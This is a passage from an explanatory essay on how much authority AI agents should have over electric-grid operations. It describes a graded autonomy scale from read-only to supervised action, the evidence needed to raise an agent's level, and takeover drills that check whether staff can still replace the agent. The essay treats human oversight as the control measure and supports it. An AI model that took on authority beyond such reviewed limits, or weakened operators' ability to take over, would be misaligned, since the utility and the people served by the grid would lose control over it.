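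Even that result would support letting the agent advise, or giving it limited powers, more strongly than letting it act alone. It would be weak evidence about emergencies unlike the 300 in the test. The agent's three failures could also recur wherever a utility used a copy, whereas operators in different control rooms tend to make different mistakes. No evidence available now comes close to justifying letting an agent act on a large grid without either a limit studied in advance or a person's approval.

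### Raising an agent's authority, and taking it back

Operators will probably want to expand an agent's powers as it gains experience. Zhang and colleagues propose treating autonomy like the setting on a relay, which engineers choose based on evidence and recheck after changes. Their scale starts at A0, where the operator uses no agent.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
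| A1, read-only | Retrieve permitted information | Every item has a labeled source, and engineers can replay the agent's work |
| A2, advisory | Also work on permitted kinds of problem and give advice | People can explain why they accepted or rejected the advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also relax permitted limits in its calculations, without carrying out the result | In rare conditions, it chooses which limits to relax according to their physical importance |
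| A4, bounded loop | Also act within set limits and make a limited amount of promises | Whole sequences of actions stay within limits, and no promises conflict |
| A5, supervised | Use all of these permissions under supervision | People have taken over successfully in drills covering rare conditions |

The storage agent would be at about A4. Even an A5 agent has to stay within a written permission that engineers have reviewed, so no level on the scale allows an agent to act without one.

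Zhang and colleagues also require evidence from rare conditions for promotions. An agent that has dispatched batteries correctly every five minutes for a year has about 105,000 successes. If the grid had no emergency that year, none of those successes shows how the agent would act in an emergency.

The rule is sound but hard to meet. In a region with three serious emergencies a year, an agent would take a century to handle the 300 emergencies needed for a 1% bound. Most of the evidence will have to come from simulators, as it does when human operators train for emergencies. An agent can then earn authority only for the kinds of emergency that testers know how to simulate, which is another reason to limit what it can do in the others.

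An agent's authority may also stop being justified because staff have become less able to take over from it. At A4 and A5, Zhang and colleagues require regular drills in which the operator disconnects the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the time the job normally allows. They expect that skill to fade during long periods without trouble, and the agent's performance figures would not show the decline. If dispatchers could once reschedule the batteries in ten minutes and now need 25, the utility should reduce the agent's authority until they have practiced enough to do it in ten again, even if the agent has never made a mistake.
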